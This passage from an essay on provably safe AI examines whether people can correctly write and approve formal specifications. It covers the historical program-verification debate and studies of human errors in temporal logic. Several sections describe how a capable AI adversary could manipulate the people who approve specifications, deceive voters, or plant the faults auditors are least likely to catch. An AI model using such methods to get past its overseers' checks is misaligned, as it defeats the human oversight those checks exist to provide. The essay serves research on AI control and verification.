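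The pivot also makes it harder to protect the drafters. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA says it moved to cybersecurity partly because events had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. This was a reason to harden computer systems quickly, but it is equally a reason to doubt that the people writing specifications can work out of reach of AI systems that might try to influence them.

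### How Dalrymple's own view has changed

Dalrymple no longer thinks the main hope lies in containing untrustworthy AI. In January 2026 he told Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, that recent models understand human values well enough that AI development, including AI's improvement of itself, is likely to turn out acceptably. He put the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he still considered unacceptable. That same month, in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (Dalrymple and Alfour, 2026), he said that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading models seemed to have grasped what it means to be good, rather than just mirroring human values. From 2016 to 2023 he had taken systems such as AlphaZero, which taught itself to play board games at a superhuman level, as strong evidence that strategic ability can develop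 without moral ability.

He still supports formal verification, but partly for a different reason. He told Vals that people can trust AI agents to have good intentions without trusting them to avoid mistakes, and that verification helps remove the confabulations and deceptions that remain. He also had little hope left for international regulation and thought powerful AI would inevitably spread. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* interview of July 2026, he still described the ARIA programme as a containment vessel for unsafe AI, which he compared to uranium. People would keep the AI inside, have it produce software with proofs, and take out only what passed the check.

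Dalrymple's optimism gives other people little reason to worry less about specifications, because it rests partly on his own conversations with the models, and he told Vals that this evidence is not transferable. Vals objected that many users say Opus 4.5, one of the models Dalrymple finds most encouraging, regularly lies to them or makes mistakes. If Dalrymple is right, the models' help with drafting is much less dangerous than it seemed in 2023, but if he is wrong, people will be auditing specifications with the help of assistants more capable than the ones he originally thought safe.

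## The case that the human link undoes the guarantee

Even with honest and capable assistants, somebody has to decide that a specification is good enough to enforce. Some critics think this decision undoes the guarantee. Put together from several writers, their argument is:

1. A proof of safety is always a proof that a system meets some specification.
2. To prove that the specification is right, people need a further specification that states what "right" means.
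3. This cannot go on for ever, so at some point a person accepts a specification without proof.
4. A capable enough adversary can influence that person's judgement.
5. So every proof of safety depends on a judgement that a capable enough adversary can influence.

Take the hospital pump. Its rule, S₀, allows at most 50 units of sedative in any four hours. To check the rule, the hospital might prove that a pump obeying S₀ keeps the sedative in the patient's blood below a certain level (S₁), and that a patient below this level keeps breathing (S₂):

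S₀ ⇒ S₁ ⇒ S₂

The chain can stop there, because nobody needs a proof that patients should keep breathing. This is progress, since almost anyone can judge S₂ and few people can judge S₀. But each arrow needs its own model. The first depends on how fast patients absorb the sedative, and the second on how much of it stops them breathing. As the final rule gets easier to judge, the hospital has more models to get right, and people have to accept those models without proof too.

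If the premises are true, no guarantee is unconditional. A guarantee could still be useful, because premise 4 leaves open how often the adversary succeeds, and the regress argument shows only that its chance of success isn't zero. Suppose an adversary has a 90% chance of finding a usable flaw in the hospital's unproven programs. If the hospital demands proofs instead, the adversary may have to mislead the people who approve the rule. Its chance of success might then be 5%, or 95% if it is extremely persuasive.

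### The debate over program proofs

Computer scientists debated the first three premises long before anyone applied them to superintelligence. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that program verification was bound to fail. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because their colleagues read the proof, put it in their own words, use the result and find that it holds up. Nobody would do this for the proof of a program, since the proof of a 300-line program might run to 20,000 lines. A programmer whose verifier printed "VERIFIED" would know that the program was formally correct, but not that it was dependable or safe.

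The complaint about unreadable proofs is weak against proof-carrying code, because a short checker can go through a proof that no person ever reads. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026), a paper on machine-generated mathematics, notes that many people treat the 1979 argument as refuted because proof software has succeeded. It argues that part of it survives as a problem of quantity, because the number of certified claims no longer depends on how many people are willing to produce them, while people still have to work out what the claims mean.

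De Millo and colleagues also made two points about specifications that hold up better. A program's requirements begin as an informal idea of what somebody wants, and the program is formal, so at least one step between them has to be informal. This is roughly premise 3. They added that a specification is a useful check on a program only if people derive the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, programmers revise either the program or the specification in light of the other. If one AI system helps to write both, it can fit the specification to a program it has already worked out.

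Several readers extended the argument in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a collection of letters to the journal. Harvey Abramson imagined running an automatic verifier on itself and asked why anyone would believe it if it printed "Verified". If a higher-level verifier had to check the first one, something would have to check that verifier too, "ad infinitum". Joshua Turner, who worked for an insurance company, pointed out that somebody must encode the specification before a machine can use it, and that this encoding is another program. A verifier can therefore show that two encodings agree, but not that either one does what the customer had in mind. Roman Yampolskiy returned to chains of verifiers in a 2017 paper on "verifier theory and unverifiability", which the survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) cites.

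John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave two answers to the regress of verifiers in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989). First, a verifier is a single program, so if many people are going to use it, it's worth putting a great deal of work into checking it by hand. Second, it's worth running the verifier on itself. This isn't conclusive, but a bug is unlikely to take exactly the form that makes a verifier wrongly report that it is correct.

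Both are good answers to Abramson, who raised the problem of accidental error. The second fails against an adversary, who would plant exactly that unlikely bug. Neither helps much with Turner's problem. One verifier can serve everyone, but each job needs its own specification. McCarthy accepted that a specification might not describe what the customer wanted and suggested redundant specifications as a partial remedy.

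Defenders of verification also reply that specifications are easier to get right than programs. Crocker (2019) argued in *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, that a specification is or should be much shorter and simpler than the program that implements it, and so should contain many fewer errors. Turner had assumed that the two would be about the same length. Each is right about some cases. The pump's dose limit fits on one line, but a formal definition of harm could easily be longer than the pump's software.

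Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who wrote one of the 1979 letters, thought that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that its correctness isn't a matter for "a general election". In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he said the three critics had made excellent observations but drawn the wrong conclusions. He thought they had made people choose between engineering that ignored verification and a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in.

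### The moon over Greenland

On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals back to earth. Smith (1985) discussed this incident in *The Limits of Correctness*, a talk for a conference of physicians against nuclear war. He thought a proof of the warning software would have achieved very little, because the designers had not thought of the moon. A proof could show that the program matched its specification, but both came from the same wrong model of the world.

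For this reason Smith wanted computer scientists to stop calling such proofs "correctness" and call them "relative consistency". He gave the example of a program that factors a number C. The specification asks for numbers A and B with:

A × B = C

Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. If the writer then adds that neither number may be 1, a program can return −1 and −14. Someone can notice either problem by running the program once. There are few safe chances to test a specification for a missile-warning system or a superintelligence this way.

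People prevented a disaster in 1960, when the officials who met to assess the threat doubted the alarm, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith saw a dilemma here. Designers can prove more about a system that leaves people out, but then nobody can step in when the model is wrong. People could correct its mistakes, but designers can prove very little about what those people will do. Tegmark and Omohundro would mostly leave people out of individual decisions, because an AI system could manipulate people. That would protect against false messages to officials, but it would also remove officials like those who recognized the false alarm in 1960.

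In the regress argument, one person's judgement ends the chain, but Smith pointed out that there are usually several people involved and that they want different things. For example, the public wants peace. The President takes this to mean a strong defence, the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and so on down to a technician whose program has to tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. If being correct means doing what somebody intended, it isn't obvious whose intention counts. An adversary needs to mislead only one of these people, provided the others will pass on that person's decision without checking it.

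### Proofs about machines and about pilots

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which cause physical machines to do things. He wrote that a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform was "not even a theoretical possibility".

The reaction was furious. In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter of March 1989, ten computer scientists accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man. They said no one in the field claimed to offer an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied that two of its leading figures, Hoare and Dijkstra, had claimed that. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but isn't conclusive. He said nobody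 should pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

Insults aside, the two sides held fairly similar views. Both accepted that a proof about a physical machine depends on assumptions about the machine. Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification can show only "the consistency of two formal models", which is almost exactly how Smith put it. Others remain impatient with Fetzer. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, wondered what a trained logician could have been thinking.

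McCarthy gave the most useful reply. He imagined a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification covers what the program does with its inputs and outputs, such as clearing a plane to land only after the previous plane has left the runway. A proof can establish this from the program's text. Another specification is that the planes land safely, which also depends on the sensors, the radio and whether pilots follow instructions. Given a mathematical theory of pilots and planes, a proof can cover safe landings too, and verification is then applied mathematics like any other.

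This answers Fetzer quite well. It also shows that extending the proof to cover approvers would require a mathematical theory of how a person responds to a superintelligence's arguments.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone, make Fetzer's point about hardware with a more recent example. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "No". They think proving an AI safe is probably impossible, because people may be wrong about how the world works. A proof from a computer's circuit diagram might show that no program can change a certain memory cell without writing to it. But an attack called rowhammer changes the cells on either side so rapidly that the electrical disturbance alters the one in the middle.

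Omohundro also uses rowhammer as an example, but he concludes that the model of the chip should include its electromagnetic physics. That would work for a known effect like rowhammer but not for one that nobody has discovered, and a superintelligence would be unusually good at discovering such effects. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for stopping instead of asking for better proofs. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, whose occupants should stop it rather than argue about airbags.

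### The impregnable fortress

The critics of the 1970s and 1980s worried mostly about mistakes, such as taking the moon for a missile attack, rather than deliberate manipulation. The best-known argument for premise 4 comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had worked on cryptography. Dai imagines someone who builds an impregnable fortress to protect himself and his property. Instead of attacking the walls, an unfriendly AI gives him a wrong philosophical argument that he finds extremely convincing, and he abandons his own goals for the AI's. Dai asks whether he has kept his property, and asks the same about an owner whose robot servant starts serving the AI while believing it still serves him.

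The fortress met its specification. No one entered without the owner's consent, and a proof of this is still valid. To rule out what happened, the specification would have to require that nobody has "subverted" the owner, and Dai asks how anyone could define this without referring to the owner's goals.

The obvious definitions of subversion fail. If a person counts as subverted whenever an AI's argument changes his goals, then so does someone who gives up meat after an AI accurately describes a slaughterhouse. If only wrong arguments count, the specification needs a formal account of which philosophical arguments are wrong. Asking whether he would have objected in advance to his new goals doesn't solve the problem, because a slave owner would have objected to becoming an abolitionist.

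Dai's argument is weaker when the owner's consent can't change anything. If the gate stays locked for ten years whatever anyone wants, it doesn't matter what the owner comes to believe in the meantime. But then he also can't open it if the fortress catches fire. Dalrymple thinks supervisors should accept no argument from a superintelligence except a checked proof. This protects them only if the superintelligence isn't communicating with them in some other way.

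### The exchange with Omohundro

In 2024, Dai put the fortress argument to Omohundro in an online discussion of the projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro had just proposed. Besides software and hardware, the two wanted to formalise money, contracts, voting and the structures of government, then have AI design provably effective versions and run them on secure hardware. Dai doubted that anyone understood human values or agency well enough to state what such systems should achieve, and he didn't expect philosophers to reach that understanding in time.

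Dai's experience with cryptography made him more pessimistic. Cryptographers publish proofs that a scheme is secure, and then someone finds that the proof is wrong or that its definition of "secure" left something out. He said this was still happening after decades of work on definitions much simpler than "safe".

Omohundro answered that the urgent problem was more basic. AI systems would soon attack banks, communications and elections too fast for any but automated defences, and those defences would need rules that attackers couldn't exploit. He agreed that deeper philosophical questions remained but thought society could leave them for later if it built a way to make the choices. He suggested formalising prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, and quadratic voting, in which the cost of casting several votes on one issue rises with the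 square of their number. People could then be confident that these systems worked as intended.

Dai replied that proving a voting system works as designed was a much lower ambition. He thought this made it more feasible but did nothing about bioweapons designed by AI or the man in the fortress, and he couldn't see how it was an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro said the low ambition was only for the first stage, since nobody can build trustworthy social contracts on hardware that attackers can break. He would welcome a pause, and had signed a letter calling for one, but he thought people should use the extra time to build provable safety.

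Omohundro is right about the order of work, because changing votes inside a machine may be much easier than changing millions of minds. But Dai has the stronger argument about the fortress. A proof that a machine counts every vote correctly remains valid even if an AI system has deceived most of the voters. Lamport refused to let an election decide whether a theorem is true, but under Omohundro's proposal an election could help decide which theorems the hardware requires proofs of. An adversary that could influence voters would therefore not need to prove anything false.

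### Safety as a property of the whole system

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, turned down an invitation to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. He supports the research but doesn't think any of the approaches guarantees safety. He sees safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the software. If a pump blocks a large dose of a sedative and a nurse in a hurry injects it by hand, the patient is in danger even though the proof about the pump is correct.

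He suggested trying to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the biologist Kevin Esvelt's research. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that a world model and a safety specification haven't solved the problem but have "just moved it around a bit", since somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. This criticism is a little unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, since outsiders can at least dispute a written model.

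Andrew Dickson has made a similar case with the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that the lander's software would not fail because of bugs in its own design, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even perfect software verification would leave the other 80%. One reader objected that Dickson had attacked the most extreme claims and ignored narrower ones, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The objection is fair, but someone still has to decide which pathogens the proof should cover.

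This problem arises even with a mechanical lock. Hatfield-Dodds and Goldhaber bet on whether anyone would produce a provably unpickable one by the end of 2026. Before they could settle the terms, others pointed out that "picking" had no agreed definition and that any formal definition would have gaps, so the two appointed a judge to decide whether the definition was adequate. He said he knew little about the field and would probably follow a majority vote of his colleagues. The deadline has not passed and Goldhaber hasn't conceded, but he has put his chances of winning below 10% because the projects he expected had not started.

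### Whether a specification of harm can be complete

Smith doubted that anyone could write down everything they want even from a refrigerator. A contract might specify the temperature, price and electricity consumption but omit that it shouldn't fling projectiles when the door opens. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, claims it is mathematically certain that a specification of a concept such as "harm" will leave something out.

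Let O be the true answer to whether something is harmful, and let D be the answer the specification gives. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the true answer is before anyone consults the specification, and the mutual information I(O; D) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young states that whenever a concept is external to the specification and at all ambiguous, so that H(O) > 0:

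I(O; D) < H(O)

So some uncertainty always remains, however much data the designers collect. But ambiguity alone doesn't imply this. Young relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about its source, and it allows the two sides to be equal. For example, if O is the toss of a fair coin and D always matches it, both sides equal one bit. To make the inequality strict, Young has to assume that harm is external in a sense that prevents any specification from settling every case. This is plausible, since doctors have argued about harm for millennia, but it is very nearly the same as the conclusion. Young describes the work as ongoing, and the paper states the theorem without a full proof.

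A rule can also be incomplete without being unsafe. Suppose a pump receives 1,000 dose requests, of which 100 would harm the patient. A cautious rule refuses 300 requests, including all the harmful ones. A more accurate rule refuses 99 of the harmful ones and nothing else. Young proposes measuring the quality of alignment by the ratio I(O; D)/H(O). On this measure the cautious rule scores about 41% and the accurate one about 98%, even though only the accurate one harms a patient. However, the cautious rule denies 200 patients a dose they could safely have had.

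Young's own answer to incomplete specifications is to physically limit a machine's speed, force and reach, so that the limits hold whatever its software does. A circuit breaker, for example, responds only to the current, so persuasion can't stop it from tripping. But somebody still has to choose its rating, and an adversary who wants more current can try to persuade the electrician to install a breaker with a higher one.

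## Whether people can write and check a formal specification correctly

A rule protects people only if its writer states what they meant or a checker notices that they didn't. Both tasks are hard even when nobody is trying to deceive the writer or the checker. Researchers have studied them mostly with temporal logic, a family of formal languages for rules about what happens over time, such as "the pump never runs while its door is open". The formulas in their experiments are far shorter than any plausible definition of harm, though the participants also had far less time than a professional auditor would.

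### Readers who approve unsafe rules

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 adults to check specifications for plans in a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home without running into the red players, who stand still. Each participant saw a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic (STL), which can set time limits on events. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some plan would satisfy it and lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

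On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered that they did would have scored about 50%.

Participants had the most trouble with unsafe specifications. They were right more often than wrong when a specification guaranteed a win, but wrong more often than right, and by a wider margin, when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped once they found a winning plan, instead of looking for a losing one.

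It's easy to construct a rule that catches such a reader. Suppose blue starts at home and the specification is:

F[0,20](blue is at the flag) and F[0,20](blue is at home)

F[0,20] means "at some point in the next 20 steps". Most people would take this to mean that blue fetches the flag and comes back. But blue is already at home at step 0, so the second half is true before anyone moves. A plan in which blue walks to the flag and stays there satisfies the specification and doesn't win. A correct version puts one condition inside the other:

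F[0,20](blue is at the flag and F[0,20](blue is at home))

Now blue has to be at home within 20 steps of reaching the flag.

Participants who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28. The 13 who knew the subject well were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. An organisation therefore couldn't use its experts' confidence to decide which of their approvals to recheck.

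Siu and colleagues showed participants some specifications as formulas, some as decision trees and some in English. Participants liked the English best but did not do detectably better with it, so the symbols in the formulas don't seem to have been the main difficulty.

The participants were new to the task and earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer. Siu and colleagues decline to predict from these results how professionals would perform. A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested active learning, a standard teaching method. Average accuracy was 65% and did not differ significantly between people who had active learning, active learning with feedback, or neither.

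This matters because researchers have no better evidence elsewhere that people can read such rules. Siu and colleagues searched papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that described temporal logic specifications as interpretable. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

### One red light

Writing a formula is harder than reading one. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed students on a university logic course and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. The participants already knew linear temporal logic (LTL), a simpler relative of STL without time limits. The researchers began the project after a talk whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience had noticed.

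*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by an overlapping team (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues), added other students and 24 people from an expert symposium. The table gives the share of wrong answers in each study. The surveys used different questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Group | Explaining a formula in English | Writing a formula from English |
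|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| Embedded-systems students, after one lecture | 39% | 63% |
| Expert symposium, 2023 | 20% | 34% |

One question asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state, though not necessarily the first. Two formal-methods researchers and fifteen students made the same mistake, which in its simplest form is:

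eventually(Red and after(always(not Red)))

Here "after" means "in the next state". The formula requires that at some point the light is on and from then on stays off. Suppose the light goes on, off, on, and then off for good. At the third state it is on, and it never comes on again, so the formula is true even though the light has been on twice. The correct formula also has to keep the light off beforehand:

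(not Red) until (Red and after(always(not Red)))

People also misread "until". In LTL, "x until y" is true only if y eventually happens, and nine of the eleven logic students in the 2022 group missed this at least once. Teaching slides by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), *Eventually, Understanding*, use the rule "no cookie until the homework is done". In LTL, a child who never does the homework breaks this rule even if they never eat a cookie.

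The same mistake would be more serious in a rule that a door stays locked until an approver signs. On a strict reading, the rule fails if nobody ever signs, so a machine that has to satisfy it must somehow get a signature. The writer almost certainly meant the weaker reading, which allows the door to stay locked forever.

Teaching helps. After a single lecture, one class in the later study gave 92% correct answers on ordinary LTL, better than the researchers tested in the earlier study. Participants also had no software to test their formulas on, which they would have at work. But a specification contains many formulas. If each of 20 formulas has a 2% chance of still being wrong after review, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 33%.

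### Errors that survived in verified systems

Survey answers are first drafts, so finished work is a fairer test. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar each keep copies of data on several computers and have to stop the copies from contradicting one another. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

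| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | An assertion in a client program was always true, so it tested nothing |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| Unverified code around the verified program | 11 | A server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces |
| The verified protocols themselves | 0 | |

The zero is impressive. These protocols are notoriously difficult to program, and Fonseca and colleagues' survey of known bugs in unverified systems turned up many protocol errors, even in mature ones. The proofs did the job that people most needed them to do. (The three tool faults are failures of the trusted base rather than of anyone's specification.)

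In all eleven cases in the third row, the proof relied on a false assumption about the surrounding code or the machine. Chapar's servers, for instance, ran an algorithm designed for a reliable network over a connection that can lose or duplicate messages. This is the same sort of error as assuming that the pharmacist always loads the standard solution, and here it was far more common than misstating the goal.

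The more worrying of the two specification bugs was in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, so a server asked to add one to a counter could wrongly add two. IronFleet's server ignored repeated requests, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification.

Neither specification bug made the actual servers misbehave, because the programmers had included sensible behavior that the specification didn't require. An AI system searching for any program that passes the check might not include it, as with the pump's rule about repeated doses.

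IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission, and that they did not take "linearizability", the property they had proved, to include handling each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues thought most users would expect that guarantee. The two groups of experts disagreed about what a standard technical term covers, and a reviewer could have read every symbol correctly and still missed the problem.

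Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample. They also looked mainly at the systems' source code and specifications, so they may have undercounted faults elsewhere, such as in the operating system.

### A correct proof of an easier problem

Since 2025, AI systems have been proving theorems fast enough to provide a new kind of evidence about whether people write formal specifications correctly. Mathematicians can state a problem in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker, and have an AI system look for a proof. If the proof passes, people only have to check whether the formal statement matches the problem they meant to state.

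The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which enthusiasts now collect on a website. In November 2025 Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of problem 124. Nguyễn (2025) announced the proof to other Lean users in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* and asked whether it was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm "that we've got the statement correct".

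The problem is about sums of powers. Choose some different whole numbers, all at least 3, and call them bases. They have to satisfy:

1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once.

The proof depends on which powers count. Aristotle proved the version that includes the zeroth power, so every base also contributes a 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the available numbers in order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. Under Brown's criterion, a known result, every positive whole number is a sum of numbers from such a list if the list starts with 1 and no number exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1.

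Checking the criterion takes a few lines. Let D be any number on the list greater than 1, and let d be one of the bases. Let dᵐ be the smallest power of d that is at least D. The powers of d below D then add up to:

1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (D − 1)/(d − 1)

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least (D − 1) times the sum of the fractions 1/(d − 1). The problem requires that sum to be at least 1, so the numbers before D add up to at least D − 1. This satisfies Brown's criterion and completes the proof.

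The harder version starts from the first power or higher and requires that the bases have no common factor. For 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9, so 1, 2, 5 and 6 cannot be made from it. The problem is to determine whether such gaps eventually stop. The short argument above doesn't work here because it depends on the 1s.

Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. Apparently nobody noticed that the omission made the problem easy until the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave it to the prover Aristotle, which proved it within hours. The looseness came from a human expert's wording rather than a mistake by the prover, and it is not entirely clear which version Erdős intended in those two papers.

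Problem 728 had a similar history. It asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. The newer formal version requires a + b − n to lie between two multiples of log n. Without the upper limit, a = b = n would be a solution for any large n, because both products would equal n! × n! and a + b − n would equal n, which is above the lower limit. A forum comment, *To clear up a few misconceptions*, says that an older formal statement also exists and that the newer one is closer to the spirit of the problem.

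The commenter is fairly relaxed about this, because checking a statement takes some knowledge of Lean but is easier than finding a mistake on an obscure line of a long proof. Also, if people expect a problem to be hard and the proof turns out to be very short, they have probably missed something. This warning sign is useful for famous problems, where mathematicians have a good idea of the difficulty. It is less useful for a drug pump, because people hope the proof that the pump obeys its dose limit will be short.

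Famous problems get far more attention than ordinary ones. In an informal test in March 2026, the AI system Aristotle had to write both the formal statements and the proofs for 823 problems from a classic collection by Pólya and Szegő. It produced a valid proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of the statements meant the same as the original problem.

One problem was to show that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole-number load in exactly one way, with weights allowed on both sides of the scale. For a load of 5, the 9 goes on one side, and the 3 and the 1 go on the other with the load. Aristotle proved that there is always a way but left out the claim that there is only one. A reader who expected the full theorem could easily miss the omission, because everything in the formal statement is true and relevant.

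### Specifications that AI systems write for code

An AI system that writes a specification from a program can also copy the program's mistakes into the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested three language models, including GPT-5.5. They gave each model a task description and a C program written for that task, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. The 1,403 programs came from programming contests, and 903 of them gave wrong answers.

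A verifier ought to reject a wrong program, so in those cases a pass is bad news. Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers a and b, and the program always returns a. A model might write any of these:

- **Faithful:** the result is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. The verifier rejects the program.
- **Weak:** the result is equal to a or b. The verifier accepts the program, as it would one that always returned the smaller number.
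- **Misled:** the result is equal to a. The verifier accepts the program because the specification describes the bug.

Wang and colleagues found that wrong programs can pass because of weak and misled specifications, and that better prompting doesn't fully fix this. They had the model work out the requirement from the description before it saw the program, then revise the specification with help from a second model acting as judge. They also found that a language model reasoning about the program in ordinary English was better than the formal specifications at telling which programs matched their descriptions.

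This is a problem for anyone who hopes to add specifications to existing software automatically. It is less of a problem for Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, in which people would settle the specification before an AI system generates the code. A specification written first can't copy the code's bugs, but it can still be weak, as Aristotle's was for the weights.

*SpecSyn* (2026) presents a tool that writes specifications for real programs. In its study, 17 graduate students trained in the specification language gave the tool's specifications about the same ratings as the reference ones. This is encouraging if the tool's specifications were good, but the students may have missed faults. They weren't asked to look for planted ones, and participants in Siu and colleagues' study tended to approve whatever they were shown.

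### Whether AI help closes the gap

The best reason for optimism comes from a different task, finding flaws in summaries. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people caught about 50% more flaws when they were shown critiques written by a language model. If critiques of specifications worked as well, an auditor who catches 40 faults in 100 would catch 60.

The evidence is thinner for specifications. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) compared language models' verdicts on generated specifications with the majority view of three people. The models were useful for flagging specifications that probably contained an error, but not reliable enough to make the final decision.

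Suppose 10 specifications out of 100 are faulty, and a model flags 9 of these along with 30 sound ones. A person who reads only the flagged specifications has 39 to read instead of 100, but never sees the tenth faulty one.

Showing people examples instead of formulas is more promising. In Greenman and colleagues' symposium survey, experts made errors in 34% of the formulas they wrote and 20% of their explanations of formulas, but in only 8% of their judgments about whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. Judging whether a sequence of events is acceptable should be easier still, since it doesn't require reading a formula.

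Several tools are built on this idea. One is STL Debugger, which generates behaviours that satisfy a formula. A team of logicians used it while formalising dangerous traffic situations for *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), and they say it helped even them get their formulas right.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) goes further and has the program find the formula. The person only labels sequences of events and answers questions in plain language. For the red light, such a program could show the sequence on, off, on, then off for good, which the common wrong formula accepts and the correct one rejects. If the person says the sequence is not allowed, the program rules out the wrong formula. If each answer eliminates half the remaining candidates, ten questions are enough to choose among about 1,000. But the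 right formula has to be among those candidates, and the person has to answer every question correctly.

Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that looks for gaps in specifications without using AI. It makes random changes to a working program, such as deleting a line, and runs the verifier again. If the program still passes after losing something important, the specification probably has a gap. On three functions in IronFleet, the tool took an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to disable the protection against repeated requests while still passing the check. A computer can make that many attempts, although an unguided search can take a lot of computation. The method works only when the programmer remembered something that the specification writer forgot, because otherwise the program has no protection to remove.

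There are good ideas for helping people catch more errors, but very few measurements of whether they work. The one controlled comparison among these studies, by Hurley and colleagues, tested a teaching method and found no significant benefit. A suggestion by Siu and colleagues would be easy to test. They proposed showing readers several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that readers can't simply approve the one they are given.

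### Help from a system that people don't trust

All these results concern honest mistakes, made by people or by AI systems with no reason to mislead them. Mathematicians have already begun to take precautions against more than honest mistakes. After AI had helped prove a result for Erdős problem 367, Alexeev had Aristotle formalize the proof in Lean but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", according to a post quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. The whole job took two or three hours.

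This works well with an untrusted prover, but it leaves people to do the task they are worst at without help. The researchers in Greenman and colleagues' first study got 28% of their formulas wrong, even though the formulas described only a single panel of lights. For a large specification, refusing all help could easily cause more faults than it prevents.

A compromise is to accept only help that somebody can confirm independently, such as the disagreements between candidate specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to look for. An English paraphrase of a formula doesn't qualify, because only someone who understands the formula, and so doesn't need the paraphrase, can confirm it. Auditors who rely on the paraphrase haven't checked the formula itself.

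Confirmed examples can still mislead if the system chooses them. The pump's twenty test cases, for instance, never included a second dose. Auditors could have a separate program pick sequences at random, but if the flaw shows up in one sequence in a million, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including a sequence that shows it.

An untrusted helper also changes which detection rate matters. Suppose auditors catch 80% of faults on average but only 30% of the most confusing kind. The 80% rate applies to honest errors, which include faults of every kind. A capable adversary that could predict which faults people miss would plant only the most confusing kind, and the auditors would catch only 30% of them.

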